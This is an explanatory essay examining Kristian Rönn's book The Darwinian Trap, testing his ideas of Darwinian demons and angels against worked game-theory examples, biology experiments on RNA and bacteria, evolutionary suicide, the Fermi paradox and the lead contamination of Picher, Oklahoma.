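# Kristian Rönn's theory of Darwinian demons and angels in The Darwinian Trap

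## What Darwinian demons and angels are

Kristian Rönn's *The Darwinian Trap* (2024) is a popular book about why people, firms and states so often do damage that hardly any of them want. Rönn attributes this more to selection pressures than to bad people. Selection pressures are features of an environment that make some traits or behaviours more likely to survive and spread than others. He calls the harmful ones Darwinian demons and the ones that favour cooperation Darwinian angels. Rönn is a Swedish entrepreneur with a background in mathematics, philosophy and computer science. He worked on global catastrophic risks at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then co-founded Normative, which makes carbon accounting software for companies. The book has three parts. The first introduces demons and traces them through everyday life and the history of life on Earth. The second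 covers present dangers, which Rönn sorts into races for resources, power and intelligence. The third covers ways to replace demons with angels.

### Definitions

Rönn has defined a demon several times, with slightly different wording each time. In the book's prologue, which his Swedish publisher Fri Tanke offers as a sample, he defines it as an evolutionary selection pressure that favours behaviour which maximises survival in the short run but has bad consequences in the long run. *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, the first of his three forum posts summarising the book, calls a demon a selection pressure that leads to "short-sighted, goal-oriented" behaviour and may eventually cause widespread net harm. In *Kristian Rönn on Darwinian Traps and How to Escape Them*, an episode of the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he described a demon as a pressure that makes it adaptive for any kind of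 entity to wreck the welfare or the environment around it.

These definitions differ in some cases. The prologue contrasts now with later, and the later victim could be the bearer of the trait itself. The podcast version contrasts the self with its surroundings and doesn't mention time. A species that adapts in ways that lead to its own extinction therefore fits the prologue's version even if nothing else suffers, while a pickpocket fits the podcast version and only doubtfully the prologue's. Because the forum version includes the word "net", a pressure for profit that yields cheap goods and a dirty river may or may not count, depending on whether the harm outweighs the benefit. In all the versions, a demon is roughly a pressure that rewards behaviour which helps its bearer in the short term and does wide harm over time.

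They also agree that a demon is outside the person. The American publisher's blurb for *The Darwinian Trap* instead calls demons "deeply rooted impulses". Rönn is partly to blame for the confusion, because just before the definition in the prologue he calls the phenomenon a *drift*, which is Swedish for a drive or an urge. And when he names the demon that ruined Picher, a mining town in Oklahoma, he first says "profit maximisation" and then corrects himself, saying he means the economic pressure under which profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones go under. His argument requires demons to be pressures, because the cure for impulses would be better people, or at least people with more self-control. Sacking the chief executive does little about a pressure, since the successor answers to the same board and the board to the same investors. This is why Rönn argues against "bad apples" explanations,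 though he writes in Fri Tanke's extract that people who give in to a pressure and act selfishly should still answer for it.

A demon also differs from what economists call a perverse incentive, a reward that worsens the problem it was meant to solve, because a demon need not have a designer. Rönn's example of a perverse incentive is Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials paid a bounty for every rat's tail. The catchers cut off tails and let the rats go to breed, and some people started rat farms. The officials had designed the scheme and could cancel it, as they did after a few months. Rönn argues that wherever an environment gives individuals a better chance of surviving by harming others, more and more of them will come to behave that way, whether or not anyone set the rules. The two categories still overlap, since he says only that demons are not *necessarily* anyone's creation,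 and his own list of demons includes police ticketing quotas, which people designed.

Rönn's two definitions of angels differ more than his definitions of demons do. In the prologue, angels are pressures aligned with human values, which encourage people to protect things like happiness, health and stability. In the second forum post, Rönn's *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*, an angel is "a selection pressure that fosters mutually beneficial cooperation". He uses the body as an example. A single cell might do best by copying itself without limit, as cancer cells do, but the organism survives only if its cells limit their copying. Cooperation can benefit everyone taking part and nobody else, so a pressure that holds a price-fixing cartel together is an angel under the forum definition but plainly not under the prologue's. Rönn told Rutt that cooperation can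 be bad too, for instance in a culture or state that keeps itself going by punishing its members harshly. The narrower forum definition is more useful for analysis, as long as readers don't assume that angels always produce good results.

### Variation, selection and retention

Rönn applies the theory to companies and countries as well as animals because he thinks natural selection occurs in any system with three features: the members of a population differ (variation), the differences affect how well they survive (selection), and the traits that help them survive carry over into the future population (retention).

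In Rönn's example, some mice are brown and some are grey. Birds of prey find the brown ones harder to spot, so more of them survive to breed, their young are brown, and the population darkens. Rönn compares this to social media platforms, which differ in how they deliver content and hold attention. When one platform introduces infinite scroll or an algorithm that promotes outrage, its users stay longer. Rivals have to adopt the same features to keep up, which eventually makes them standard across the industry.

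The parallel between platforms and mice is loose. Mice inherit their traits, but a losing platform design can disappear without any platform dying, because its owners copy the winner. The book's own example, at least in the Swedish edition, is closer to biology. Media firms funded by advertising outgrow those funded by subscriptions because readers prefer not to pay, and the successful firm then founds subsidiaries on the same model. Rönn also addresses the objection that people run companies and can choose what to do. He replies that it makes no real difference whether a hawk picks out a mouse or a reader picks out a news source, as long as the three conditions hold.

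That is fair, since imitating whoever is doing best can produce the same arithmetic as differential breeding. But the conditions establish only that something will spread, not that it is harmful or that managers copy on the basis of this quarter's numbers and ignore the next decade's. One reader of the forum post asked whether Rönn was using "evolution" only by analogy, since nobody explains the business cycle with gene frequencies. The reader also pointed out that natural selection accounts for the body's defences against cancer and for viruses that spare their hosts. Whether a given pressure is a demon depends on the payoffs.

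### A fishing game

Rönn uses a small table about fishing quotas to show why demons are hard to escape, and describes the outcomes in words. If all players follow the quota, the stock lasts. If one overfishes while the others hold back, that player gains in the short term and the others face depletion. If all overfish, the stock collapses quickly and everyone loses. The numbers below, which are illustrative and not Rönn's, make the logic easier to check. They show one boat's earnings when it meets another.

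| | Other boat keeps the quota | Other boat overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Boat keeps the quota** | 3 | 0 |
| **Boat overfishes** | 5 | 1 |

Each boat earns more by overfishing, whatever the other does. If the other keeps the quota, a boat earns 5 by overfishing and 3 by keeping the quota too. If the other overfishes, a boat earns 1 by overfishing and 0 by keeping the quota. So both overfish and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by both keeping the quota. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Rönn calls this equilibrium inefficient because another outcome would be better for both boats.

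Suppose many boats meet at random and a share *x* of them keep the quota. A quota-keeper earns 3*x* on average, and an overfisher earns 5*x* + (1 − *x*), or 4*x* + 1. The overfisher's advantage is therefore *x* + 1, which is positive at every *x* and largest when nearly everyone keeps the quota. If the behaviour that earns more spreads, by breeding or by copying, quota-keeping shrinks from any starting point until it is gone. (In the replicator equation, the standard model of this process, *x* changes at the rate −*x*(1 − *x*)(*x* + 1).) Rönn's claim that defectors, those who gain at the expense of cooperators, eventually take over a mixed population holds exactly in this game.

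The outcome depends on the order of the payoffs, which Rönn's verbal table does not settle. Suppose that when both boats overfish, they wreck the fishery at once and each loses 1. A boat facing an overfisher then does better to keep the quota and get 0 than to overfish too. The overfisher's advantage becomes 3*x* − 1, and the population settles with a third of the boats still keeping the quota. That is a bad result, but it isn't the universal defection Rönn describes, and harming others is no longer what he calls "the only rational option". Anyone who calls a real case an inescapable demon has to show that defecting is still the better choice when everybody else defects.

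With the original numbers, a fine of 1.5 for overfishing cuts its advantage to *x* − 0.5. Overfishing then earns more and spreads when more than half the boats keep the quota, while keeping the quota earns more and spreads when fewer do. The population settles with half the boats overfishing and every boat earning 1.5. The fine is large enough to deter a boat from overfishing against another overfisher, where the gain is only 1, but too small to deter it against a boat that keeps the quota, where the gain is 2. A fine of 2.5 makes the advantage *x* − 1.5, which is always negative, so eventually every boat keeps the quota, earns 3, and pays no fine.

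The fine is a Darwinian angel in the forum's sense, a pressure that makes mutually beneficial cooperation worthwhile. The smaller fine shows that an angel can be too weak to bring about full cooperation. Rönn gave Rutt a similar explanation of real quotas, saying that fishermen respect them because a state can fine or jail those who don't. The game assumes that such a state exists, has inspectors and is honest.

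A commenter on the forum post objected that defectors need not win if cooperators can deal mainly with one another. In the fishing game, if a boat is sure to meet its own kind six times in ten and meets a random boat the other four, keeping the quota earns 0.8 − 0.4*x* more than overfishing at every *x*, even without a fine. Rönn accepted the point and answered that we should expect to find ourselves somewhere cooperation is common, since complex life depends on it. That may explain why we see so much cooperation, but it doesn't support the general claim that selection drives cooperators out, which holds when meetings are random but can fail when individuals tend to meet their own kind.

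Rönn describes evolution as a "universal optimization algorithm". A reader named Dan called this a common misconception and cited *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a book by the philosopher Samir Okasha. Another reader replied that Okasha repeatedly accepts that selection is an optimising process, and discusses the limits of the idea without ever using the word "algorithm". Rönn said he used "process" and "algorithm" more or less as synonyms and would happily switch to "process".

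The quarrel over the word "optimisation" fizzled out, but it raises a real question about what is being optimised. In the unfined game the average catch per boat is 1 + 3*x* − *x*², which falls steadily from 3 to 1 as quota-keepers disappear. At each step the better-earning behaviour spreads and the fleet as a whole gets poorer. Readers will misunderstand this case if they take "optimisation" to mean that a population moves towards what is good for it. Rönn doesn't use the idea that way. His demons exist because selection favours individuals who do better than their current rivals, and he stressed to Rutt that it cannot look ahead.

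### Indifference and the invisible hand

Rönn concedes that selfishness does not always lead to outcomes like the fishery's. He cites Adam Smith's "invisible hand", the principle that people who pursue their own gain unknowingly serve the community, because they profit by producing what others want. He writes that free-market selfishness has been "a tremendous force for good" and has lifted billions of people out of poverty.

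Rönn then seems to take much of this back by arguing that, when resources are limited, optimising for one thing while being indifferent to another means, by default, optimising *against* the other. His example is a company with an excellent new sponge that measures its success by profit, reasoning that more profit means more sponges for more people. In doing so, it neglects its workers, its customers' safety and the environment, and the resulting harm could outweigh the benefit of cleaner dishes.

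Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) examines a formal version of this. In its model, the state of the world is a list of features, each good to have and each requiring some of a limited supply of resources. Someone then maximises a proxy, a simplified measure that counts only some of the features. In the long run, every feature the proxy leaves out falls to its lowest possible value, because lowering it frees resources to raise the features the proxy counts.

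This is stronger than what Rönn says, but it does not follow that the world gets worse. In Neth's example, the two features are happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), total value is their sum, and 2^*x* + 2^*y* may not exceed 20. Total value is highest at about 3.32 of each. Someone who maximises happiness alone ends up with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. That lowers total value if the world started with 3 of each (from 6 to 4.25), but raises it slightly if the world started with 2 of each (from 4 to 4.25). Neth's condition for real harm is that some neglected feature is above its minimum today and matters so much that any world in which it hit the minimum would be worse than the present one. It is plausible that workers' health meets this condition, but less plausible that every value a company might overlook does.

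The model also assumes that each good thing uses up resources that could have gone to the others. Even so, optimising for one goal need not work against another if the two are complementary, which is a problem for Rönn. Suppose the sponge company has 10 units to divide between machines and its workers' health, and its output is the two amounts multiplied together. An owner who wants only to maximise output will still spend 5 units on health, because sick workers make few sponges. If the workers would rather have 7, they and the owner disagree only about the last 2 units. Rönn could still make the weaker claim that someone who optimises for one goal gives the others only as much as serves that goal. Smith's invisible hand works where that amount is large.

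The overlap between what competition rewards and what is good for people can shrink. Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes a coffee plantation that competes ruthlessly but has to keep quality high enough to hold its American customers and conditions tolerable enough to hold its Ethiopian workers. Then someone discovers a pesticide that raises the yield but makes the customers ill without their knowing why. The owner is no greedier than before, but profit no longer depends on the customers' health, so the plantation sacrifices it.

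### Moloch and the choice of name

Rönn's project began with Alexander's essay, published on the blog Slate Star Codex on 30 July 2014. Alexander took the name Moloch, a Canaanite god, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, and used it for a pattern he found in arms races, sweatshops, cancer and scientific publishing. Competitors for one thing get a chance to gain an edge by sacrificing some other value. Those who take it prosper, and the rest have to follow or fail. Eventually everyone is in about the same relative position as before, but the value is gone. Alexander called these situations multipolar traps. Rönn read the essay the year it came out, began to see the same pattern behind climate change and fake news, and founded Normative a few months later.

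Much of the evolutionary reasoning is already in the essay, which has a parable about rats on a crowded island and compares bankrupt companies to unfit organisms. One forum reader suggested that the newest part of the book might be its plan for global coordination through supply chains, and Rönn agreed. He also acknowledges that the problem was already known and lists other names for it, including coordination problems, social dilemmas, the tragedy of the commons and the race to the bottom.

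The objections to Alexander's argument also apply to Rönn's. Nintil's blog reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, criticizes Alexander for assuming that people are 100% selfish and argues that niceness could win if they were 95% selfish. But in the fishing game, if each boat's crew values the other crew's earnings at 5% of its own, overfishing is still the better choice whatever the other crew does. Keeping the quota is best in both cases only if that weight is at least two thirds. Other games require less concern for others, and people may care more than 5%. But crews that care still earn less than crews that don't, so kindness could die out in a population where earnings decide who spreads.

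Rönn wanted a new name that described the phenomenon better and stressed its roots in natural selection. While he was working on the book, Liv Boeree gave a TED talk that made "Moloch" much better known. He told Rutt that if he were writing the book now, he would probably lean towards that word, since he saw no use in splitting one concept among several terms. "Moloch" would not have fit perfectly, because Boeree, who described it on the podcast Clearer Thinking as something like a god of unhealthy competition, preferred to define it around systems with many competing agents. Rönn's process also covers RNA molecules and cells, which compete only in the sense that some leave more copies than others.

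Another drawback of "Darwinian demon" was that biologists had been using the phrase for decades to mean something else, though Rönn calls the concept his own invention. In life-history theory, the study of how organisms divide their effort between growth, survival and reproduction, a Darwinian demon is an imaginary organism that faces no trade-offs and so maximises every part of fitness at once. It breeds from the moment of birth, has unlimited offspring and never dies. The usual reference is a 1979 paper by Richard Law on life histories under predation. No such organism exists, because energy spent on offspring can't also be spent on staying alive. Rönn's demon is a pressure in the environment rather than an organism, and it does its damage where trade-offs are severe.

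## Evidence from biology

### Why not everything is cancer

As a teenager, Rönn wrote simple simulations of evolution in which defectors tended to win. He told The Jim Rutt Show that this made him wonder why everything isn't cancer. If defection pays, every population should end up with only defectors, yet a human being is a colony of cells that mostly cooperate.

Rönn's answer is multi-level selection, or selection that acts at once on individuals and on the groups they form, sometimes in opposite directions. Selection among cells favours cancer, but selection among bodies favours those that control their cells, because they leave more offspring. Bodies therefore evolved ways to limit cell division, share out resources and give different cells different jobs. Rönn sees this as regulation and compares it to the European Union's fishing rules in the Baltic.

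Selection within groups can work against cooperation while selection between groups favors it. In a hypothetical example, two groups have 100 members each, one with 80 cooperators and the other with 20. Each defector leaves 1 + 2*p* offspring, where *p* is the share of cooperators in its group, and each cooperator leaves half an offspring fewer. In the first group, cooperators leave 2.1 offspring each and defectors 2.6, so the cooperators' share falls from 80% to 76%. In the second, they leave 0.9 and 1.4, and the share falls from 20% to 14%. The cooperators' share of the whole population still rises from 50% to 53%, because the more cooperative group grew more.

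That gain runs out if the same two groups persist, since defectors keep spreading inside each. It lasts only if new groups keep forming that differ from one another. Animal bodies meet this condition because each starts from a single fertilised egg. Their cells begin as near-identical copies, so a cell that limits its own growth for the body's benefit is helping its own genes, and a cancer almost always dies with the body it arose in. Rönn emphasises policing and says little about this single-cell bottleneck, though it is a large part of why so few cells need policing. Jim Rutt, the podcast's host, added that cancer mostly strikes people after they have finished having children. Selection between bodies protects health only as far as health affects the number of descendants.

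Few biologists would dispute any of this for cells, but selection between groups of animals is more controversial. In the 1960s George Williams and John Maynard Smith argued that groups usually die out too rarely, and exchange members too freely, for selection between them to outweigh selection within them. Most of their successors explained altruism by kin selection, in which genes for helping spread because the help goes to relatives who probably carry the same genes. Many theorists now treat group selection and kin selection as two ways of describing the same process, but the argument can still get heated. When Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson attacked kin selection theory in *Nature* in 2010, 137 biologists signed a reply. This dispute doesn't affect what Rönn says about cells, but his argument is easier to challenge when he extends it to tribes and nations, because they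 exchange members and copy one another.

### The major transitions

Rönn presents the history of life in a table that runs from simple molecules 4.5 billion years ago to today's nations. Each row pairs a "defective adaptation" with the cooperative one that overcame it. In the row for genes, the defectors are selfish genetic elements, stretches of DNA that move around the genome and promote their own survival even when they disrupt the organism. Other genes evolved to suppress them. In the row for multicellular organisms, cancer threatens the organism and the body's controls on cell growth contain it. The last row lists global arms races as the defection and a question mark as the remedy.

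The rows on genes and cancer fit the theory well, but others don't. In the earliest row, the defection is "asphaltization", in which small organic molecules react to form unwanted by-products. Nothing there copies itself, so by Rönn's own three conditions there is no selection and no demon. In the row for prokaryotes (bacteria and similar single cells), the defectors are viruses, which are outsiders attacking the cell rather than group members cheating.

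Rönn also claims that every major transition happened *because* angels suppressed demons. The table doesn't establish this, because it lists only the conflicts at each level and the means that now contain them, and some of those means may have evolved well after the transition they are supposed to explain. Researchers can't repeat the origin of animals to find out. RNA, which is chemically similar to DNA and may have carried the first genes, can evolve in a test tube, so its row in the table is easier to test.

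### Spiegelman's monster

Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, mixed the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, with the enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample into a fresh tube. They repeated this through 75 reactions, shortening the reaction time to 5 minutes so that only the strands that were copied fastest got through. The tubes stopped producing infectious RNA between the fourth and fifth transfers. By the 74th, the molecule had lost 83% of its length. It took up raw material 2.6 times as fast as the original, and since each copy was 17% as long, it produced new copies about 15 times as fast.

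Rönn says that this pressure, which he calls Spiegelman's Monster, favours strands of as few as 218 nucleotides, the units of RNA. That is the length of a different strand, midivariant RNA, whose sequence Spiegelman's group published in 1973. The 1967 molecule weighed about 170,000 daltons, equivalent to roughly 500 nucleotides.

The mix-up doesn't weaken Rönn's argument. It matters more that the short strands in the 1967 tubes weren't exploiting longer ones. The experimenters supplied the enzyme, so the RNA didn't need the virus's genes for building the enzyme and a coat, and it lost them. The monster is a demon in Rönn's sense only if short strands spread at the expense of longer ones that do something useful.

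Matsumura, Kun and colleagues (2016) set up a contest of that kind in *Transient compartmentalization of RNA replicators prevents extinction due to parasites*. The useful molecule was a ribozyme, an RNA that works like an enzyme, spliced into midivariant RNA. It cut a second molecule, which then glowed orange, so they could see how much useful work it was doing. In each round, they let the RNA copy itself for three hours, pooled it, and used a sample to start the next.

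In an undivided solution, faster-copying parasites wiped out the ribozyme by round 4. In a second version, the team split the liquid into about a million droplets, each 0.028 mm across, and pooled all of them after each round. The ribozyme lasted longer but had essentially vanished by round 7. In a third version, they pooled only the droplets that glowed. At round 9, more than 86% of the droplets with copied RNA still contained working ribozymes, compared with fewer than 0.05% without sorting. The team also tried starting with four parasites for every ribozyme, using a parasite that copied itself 1.46 times as fast as the ribozyme. Sorting still raised the ribozyme's share from 19% to 92% in three rounds.

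Rönn writes that a fatty membrane gave complex RNA "a sanctuary". In this experiment, compartments alone only delayed the loss of the ribozyme, and selection between droplets saved it. That result supports multi-level selection better than Rönn's own summary does. It also means that the angel was a sorting machine run by scientists, although Matsumura and colleagues argue that natural compartments could have had the same effect if those with more working molecules passed more RNA to the common pool.

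The ribozyme also did better when droplets were less crowded. At round 9, it made up 83% of the RNA with an average of 0.6 molecules per droplet, but 28% with an average of 6.9. If molecules land in droplets at random, about 73% of the occupied droplets start with exactly one molecule at the lower average, and fewer than 1% do at the higher one. A parasite alone in a droplet has no ribozyme to make its droplet glow. As with the fishing boats, cooperators do better when they mostly share with other cooperators.

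Norikazu Ichihashi's group at the University of Tokyo works with RNA that carries the gene for its own copying enzyme. Parasitic RNAs lack the gene and depend on the hosts' enzyme to be copied. In one long experiment, the hosts and parasites diversified into five lineages that continued to replicate together. *Experimental evolution toward extinction in a molecular host-parasite system* (K. Yukawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, in which the RNA lost its diversity and repeatedly went extinct over 5,000 hours and some 1,600 generations.

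The two experiments had different outcomes because the researchers handled the RNA differently. In the earlier one, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026), they moved a fifth of the mixture to a fresh vessel every five hours. In the later one, a reactor stirred it gently and continuously, so the RNA mixed more often. Yukawa's group attributed the loss of diversity to frequent dilution, which left the RNA less time to copy itself, and the extinctions to very competitive parasites and to hosts that had become worse at copying. Selection can therefore push replicators towards extinction, as Rönn says, but the same chemistry produced a stable and varied community when handled differently.

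Simulation results are just as sensitive to the set-up. Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau (2022), in *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover*, put cooperative and parasitic agents on a virtual surface and had them make occasional mistakes. Exploiters often dominated, much as they did in the programs Rönn wrote as a teenager. Agents that returned cooperation succeeded much more often once they could inherit their error rates. When those rates could also vary, cooperators took over in almost every run for a wide range of settings.

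### Cheating bacteria

Rönn's best living example is *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, a study of cheating in this species, describes how a small minority then turn into tough spores, while the rest die or stay as they were. Some mutants fail to make the chemical signals that start the process. These mutants produce few or no spores alone, but when mixed with normal cells, they respond to the others' signals and produce more than their share.

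Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer published tests of three such cheaters in 2003. According to *MyxoEE-2*, a page on the experiment from Velicer's laboratory, each cheater started as 1% of a population, and cooperators made up the rest. The mixtures then went through five cycles of growth in rich broth followed by five days of starvation. Some cheaters settled at high frequency without much effect on total numbers. Others caused a population crash and survived it, or died out in the crash while the cooperators survived. In some cases, both cheaters and cooperators died out.

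Rönn's account, in which freeriders evolve inside a colony and eventually destroy it, matches only the last outcome and omits that the experimenters introduced the cheaters. Still, that outcome is about as clear an example of a demon as biology offers. The mutants prospered by exploiting a process they could not carry out themselves, until no organisms that could carry it out remained.

In one population, a descendant of the cheater unexpectedly regained the ability to form spores after a crash. The researchers called it Phoenix. *Divergence of functional effects among bacterial sRNA paralogs*, a later genetic study, attributes the recovery to a change in one letter of DNA, which disabled a small RNA that had been suppressing spore formation. Phoenix made more spores than the original cooperator and displaced it, and the cheater strain it descended from could not exploit it. Live Science's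 *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'* says that most of the mixed populations died out, so Phoenix's recovery was lucky and not typical.

Cooperators have other defences. *The Limits of Our Explanation*, a philosophical study of cooperation in this species, discusses an experiment in which long exposure to cheaters produced a strain that suppresses them, probably with a toxin. In *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance*, a cheater failed to exploit any of the wild strains that researchers paired it with. A mutant that can severely harm its own relatives in the lab may therefore be harmless to a neighbouring colony in the soil.

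### Evolutionary suicide

Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when an adaptation benefits individuals but drives their population extinct. Rönn credits the idea to Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams, who he says discovered it fifteen years ago, but their paper on it, *Timid consumers*, came out in 1994, thirty years before his book. The paper is about animals that can lower their risk of being eaten by spending less time feeding, but have fewer young as a result.

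A simple example with invented numbers shows how that could end in extinction. Suppose predators eat 100 of a herd's 1,000 antelope each year, whatever the antelope do. An antelope that feeds full-time raises an average of 0.12 young a year and has a 10% risk of being eaten, so it adds a net 0.02 to the population. A single timid antelope that feeds half as long raises only 0.08 young but cuts its risk to 5%, so it adds 0.03, and timidity spreads. But once every antelope is timid, the predators still eat 100, so each animal's risk returns to 10%. The herd now raises only 80 young a year, so it shrinks by 20 a year instead of growing by 20. As it shrinks, the same 100 deaths fall on fewer animals, which raises each one's risk and makes hiding even more beneficial to the individual.

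All of this depends on predation staying constant. If the predators starve as the antelope dwindle, they kill fewer antelope and the herd may recover. Predators with other prey are more dangerous because they can keep hunting the antelope until the herd is gone.

Rönn also mentions bacteria that kill themselves by changing the acidity of their surroundings, which Christoph Ratzke, Jonas Denk and Jeff Gore reported in *Ecological suicide in microbes* (2018). Their *Paenibacillus* bacteria changed the pH of their medium so much that the whole population quickly died. Denser populations were more likely to do this, so helping the bacteria to grow could kill them, and slowing their growth with an antibiotic could save them. The suicide was ecological, as the title says, and didn't require a selfish mutant to spread through the population. The bacteria were behaving as they always do, but in a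 place too small to absorb the effects. The study supports Rönn's broader argument by showing that a population's growth can kill it, but it isn't a case of evolution leading a population to its death.

Rönn told The Jim Rutt Show that small cod slip through nets, so fishing favoured smaller fish, which were less fertile, and the population more or less collapsed. He said this was most likely a case of evolutionary suicide. Cod off Newfoundland did begin to mature earlier and at smaller sizes before they collapsed around 1990, but it is less clear whether their genes changed. *Genomic stability through time despite decades of exploitation in cod on both sides of the Atlantic* (Pinsky, Eikeset and colleagues, 2021) compared DNA from early twentieth-century and modern cod in Newfoundland and Norway. Across 346,290 sites in the genome, it found no substantial loss of diversity and no sign that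 selection had driven any single variant quickly through the population. It could not rule out that many small genetic changes had added up.

Evidence from the Baltic gives Rönn more support. *Genomic evidence for fisheries-induced evolution in Eastern Baltic cod* (Han et al., 2025) examines 152 fish caught between 1996 and 2019, using the growth rings in their ear stones. The length at which the fish would stop growing fell by 48% over the period, and gene variants linked to growth shifted in frequency in a way that suggests selection.

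So fishing probably did change the Baltic cod genetically, but this doesn't establish the last step in Rönn's account, that the shift to smaller fish led to the collapse. Boats were catching enormous numbers of cod, and that can make a stock collapse without any evolution. Maturing early may even have helped the cod survive while the fishing lasted. The harm may come afterwards, if small fish with fewer eggs are slow to rebuild the stock.

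### The Fragility of Life Hypothesis

Rönn then turns from cases like these to all life on Earth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is an invention that destroys civilisation, and Rönn applies the comparison to mutations. Viruses and predators are grey balls, harmful but survivable. A black ball would be a mutation that ends all life. Rönn's Fragility of Life Hypothesis is that life inherently carries the seeds of its own destruction, though he says he doesn't know whether it is true.

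Rönn answers the objection that life has lasted for about four billion years by pointing to survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from survivors alone. He imagines 10 billion sealed rooms, each with its own ecosystem. In every generation a sixth of the population is born with a "kamikaze gene" that leads to ruin, and after 126 generations one room is left. Its inhabitants conclude that life is safe because they know nothing of the other rooms.

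The arithmetic works if a sixth of the *rooms* die in each generation, since 10¹⁰ × (5/6)¹²⁶ is about 1.05, though there is still roughly a one in three chance that no room would survive. But Rönn writes that a sixth of the *individuals* carry a gene that dooms their room, and the arithmetic then fails. With 100 individuals to a room, only about 120 of the 10 billion rooms would be free of the gene after one generation, and almost certainly none after two.

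The corrected thought experiment shows that observers can only find themselves in a room where life survived, whether one room in ten billion survives or all of them do. Our existence is therefore weak evidence that life is safe, but it isn't evidence of danger either. The thought experiment assumes a death rate of one in six and explains why survivors would fail to notice it, but it gives no reason to think that the real rate is high.

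Rönn also goes a little too far when he says that the last room's history offers "no real insight" into how common the gene is, because people lived in the earlier generations too. At that death rate, if the rooms are of equal size, only about one in ten billion of the people who ever live would be born in generation 127 or later. Someone who learns that they were born that late has some reason to doubt that the rate is so high, at least if they can treat themselves as a random pick from everyone who ever lives, which philosophers dispute. On Earth, survivorship bias is strongest for the billions of years before any observers could have existed and weaker for the time since.

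### Mass extinctions and the empty sky

Since a true black ball would leave no one alive to observe it, Rönn looks for near misses. Drawing on the palaeontologist Peter Ward, he lists six catastrophes that living things may have caused. The oldest is the Great Oxidation Event of about 2.4 billion years ago, when cyanobacteria released oxygen into the air, which was poisonous to many microbes then alive. In later cases, plants or algae may have cooled the planet or removed oxygen from the sea.

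Rönn labels these causes as hypotheses, and some are weaker than others. His list has volcanic activity coming before the bacteria in both the Permian extinction, the worst on record, and the Triassic one. It leaves out the extinction of the dinosaurs, which most scientists attribute to an asteroid. The six cases also aren't examples of organisms causing their own extinction. Cyanobacteria benefited greatly from oxygen, and their descendants are still everywhere. The record does support the claim that organisms can change the whole planet in ways that kill many others, but survivors can't infer from this record how often such a change would kill everything.

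His other line of evidence is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large galaxy. Rönn argues that life may start easily wherever the chemistry is right, and that one civilisation could settle the galaxy within a few million years. Something must be preventing this, and he suggests it is natural selection itself, acting as a continuous filter. For support he cites research by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Michael Bonsall, published in 2021 as *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*.

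If a step in evolution takes 100 billion years on average and planets stay habitable for 5 billion, the step will happen in time on only a few planets. On those planets, it is about equally likely to happen at any point in the 5 billion years. The same is true if the average is 100 trillion years. A date in the fossil record therefore doesn't show whether a step was hard or almost impossible, though an easy step would usually come early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues combined the dates of several transitions, including the origin of life and of complex cells, with deliberately vague starting assumptions. They concluded that the expected waiting times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

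They also said that another explanation for the long delays, one that didn't rely on rare chance, would undermine this. Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright offered one in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025). Perhaps complex life couldn't evolve until conditions on Earth allowed it, for instance until there was enough oxygen to breathe. A step that appears to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out without a trace, or the first lineage to succeed may have left no room for others. On this view, intelligent life might arise at a fairly predictable time on any planet that goes through similar changes.

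Even if Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are right, their result gives Rönn less support than he wants. A hard step is one that usually fails to happen. A planet where life never gets past bacteria has no intelligent life, but its bacteria may be thriving. The Fragility of Life Hypothesis requires that life on such planets has died out, and the absence of visible alien civilizations can't tell us whether it has.

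When a reader of the forum post asked for the best argument against the hypothesis, Rönn replied that if life is diverse enough, no single kamikaze mutant can easily kill all of it, and whatever survives can settle into a new balance. He pointed to the competitive Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of species that compete for the same resources. These equations don't guarantee a balance. Robert May and Warren Leonard showed in 1975 that three competitors can dominate in turn, with each species' low points falling closer to zero every cycle. But the argument is still good without the equations, because survivors only need to persist, not reach a balance.

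It is strongest where damage stays local, as when cheaters wipe out one colony of *Myxococcus*. It is weaker against a mutant that changes something all living things share, such as the atmosphere. Even then, some of the microbes for which oxygen was poisonous found refuge, and their descendants live today in mud, deep water and the guts of animals.

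## Cases from markets and politics

### Picher

Rönn opens with Picher, an Oklahoma mining town. In the 1920s the district around it produced more lead and zinc than anywhere else in the world. Wages were high, and the town had shops, cinemas and a bowling alley. The mills crushed the ore, extracted the metal and piled the leftover gravel, known as chat, in heaps up to 60 metres high. By the 1960s, according to Fri Tanke's extract, the mines were empty and the people who had stayed were falling ill. Water from the flooded mines killed the fish in the creek, and children who swam in the ponds got chemical burns. A study in the 1990s found raised blood lead levels in 38.3% of Picher's children, compared with 2% in the rest of the state. The government eventually paid the last residents to leave.

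The 38.3% is accurate, but the sample was small. *Record of Decision* (1997), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cleanup plan for the area, reports that 31 of 81 Picher children tested in 1996 had raised lead levels, in surveys done for mining companies that had once worked there. The same surveys found raised levels in 10 of 16 children in neighbouring Cardin and 9 of 67 in Quapaw. An independent state survey in Picher a year earlier found a rate close to EPA's own prediction of about 22% for the town. The 2% is a statewide average, which EPA has compared with about 25% for the whole contaminated area. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but on any of these figures children in Picher were many times more likely than other Oklahoman children to have raised lead levels.

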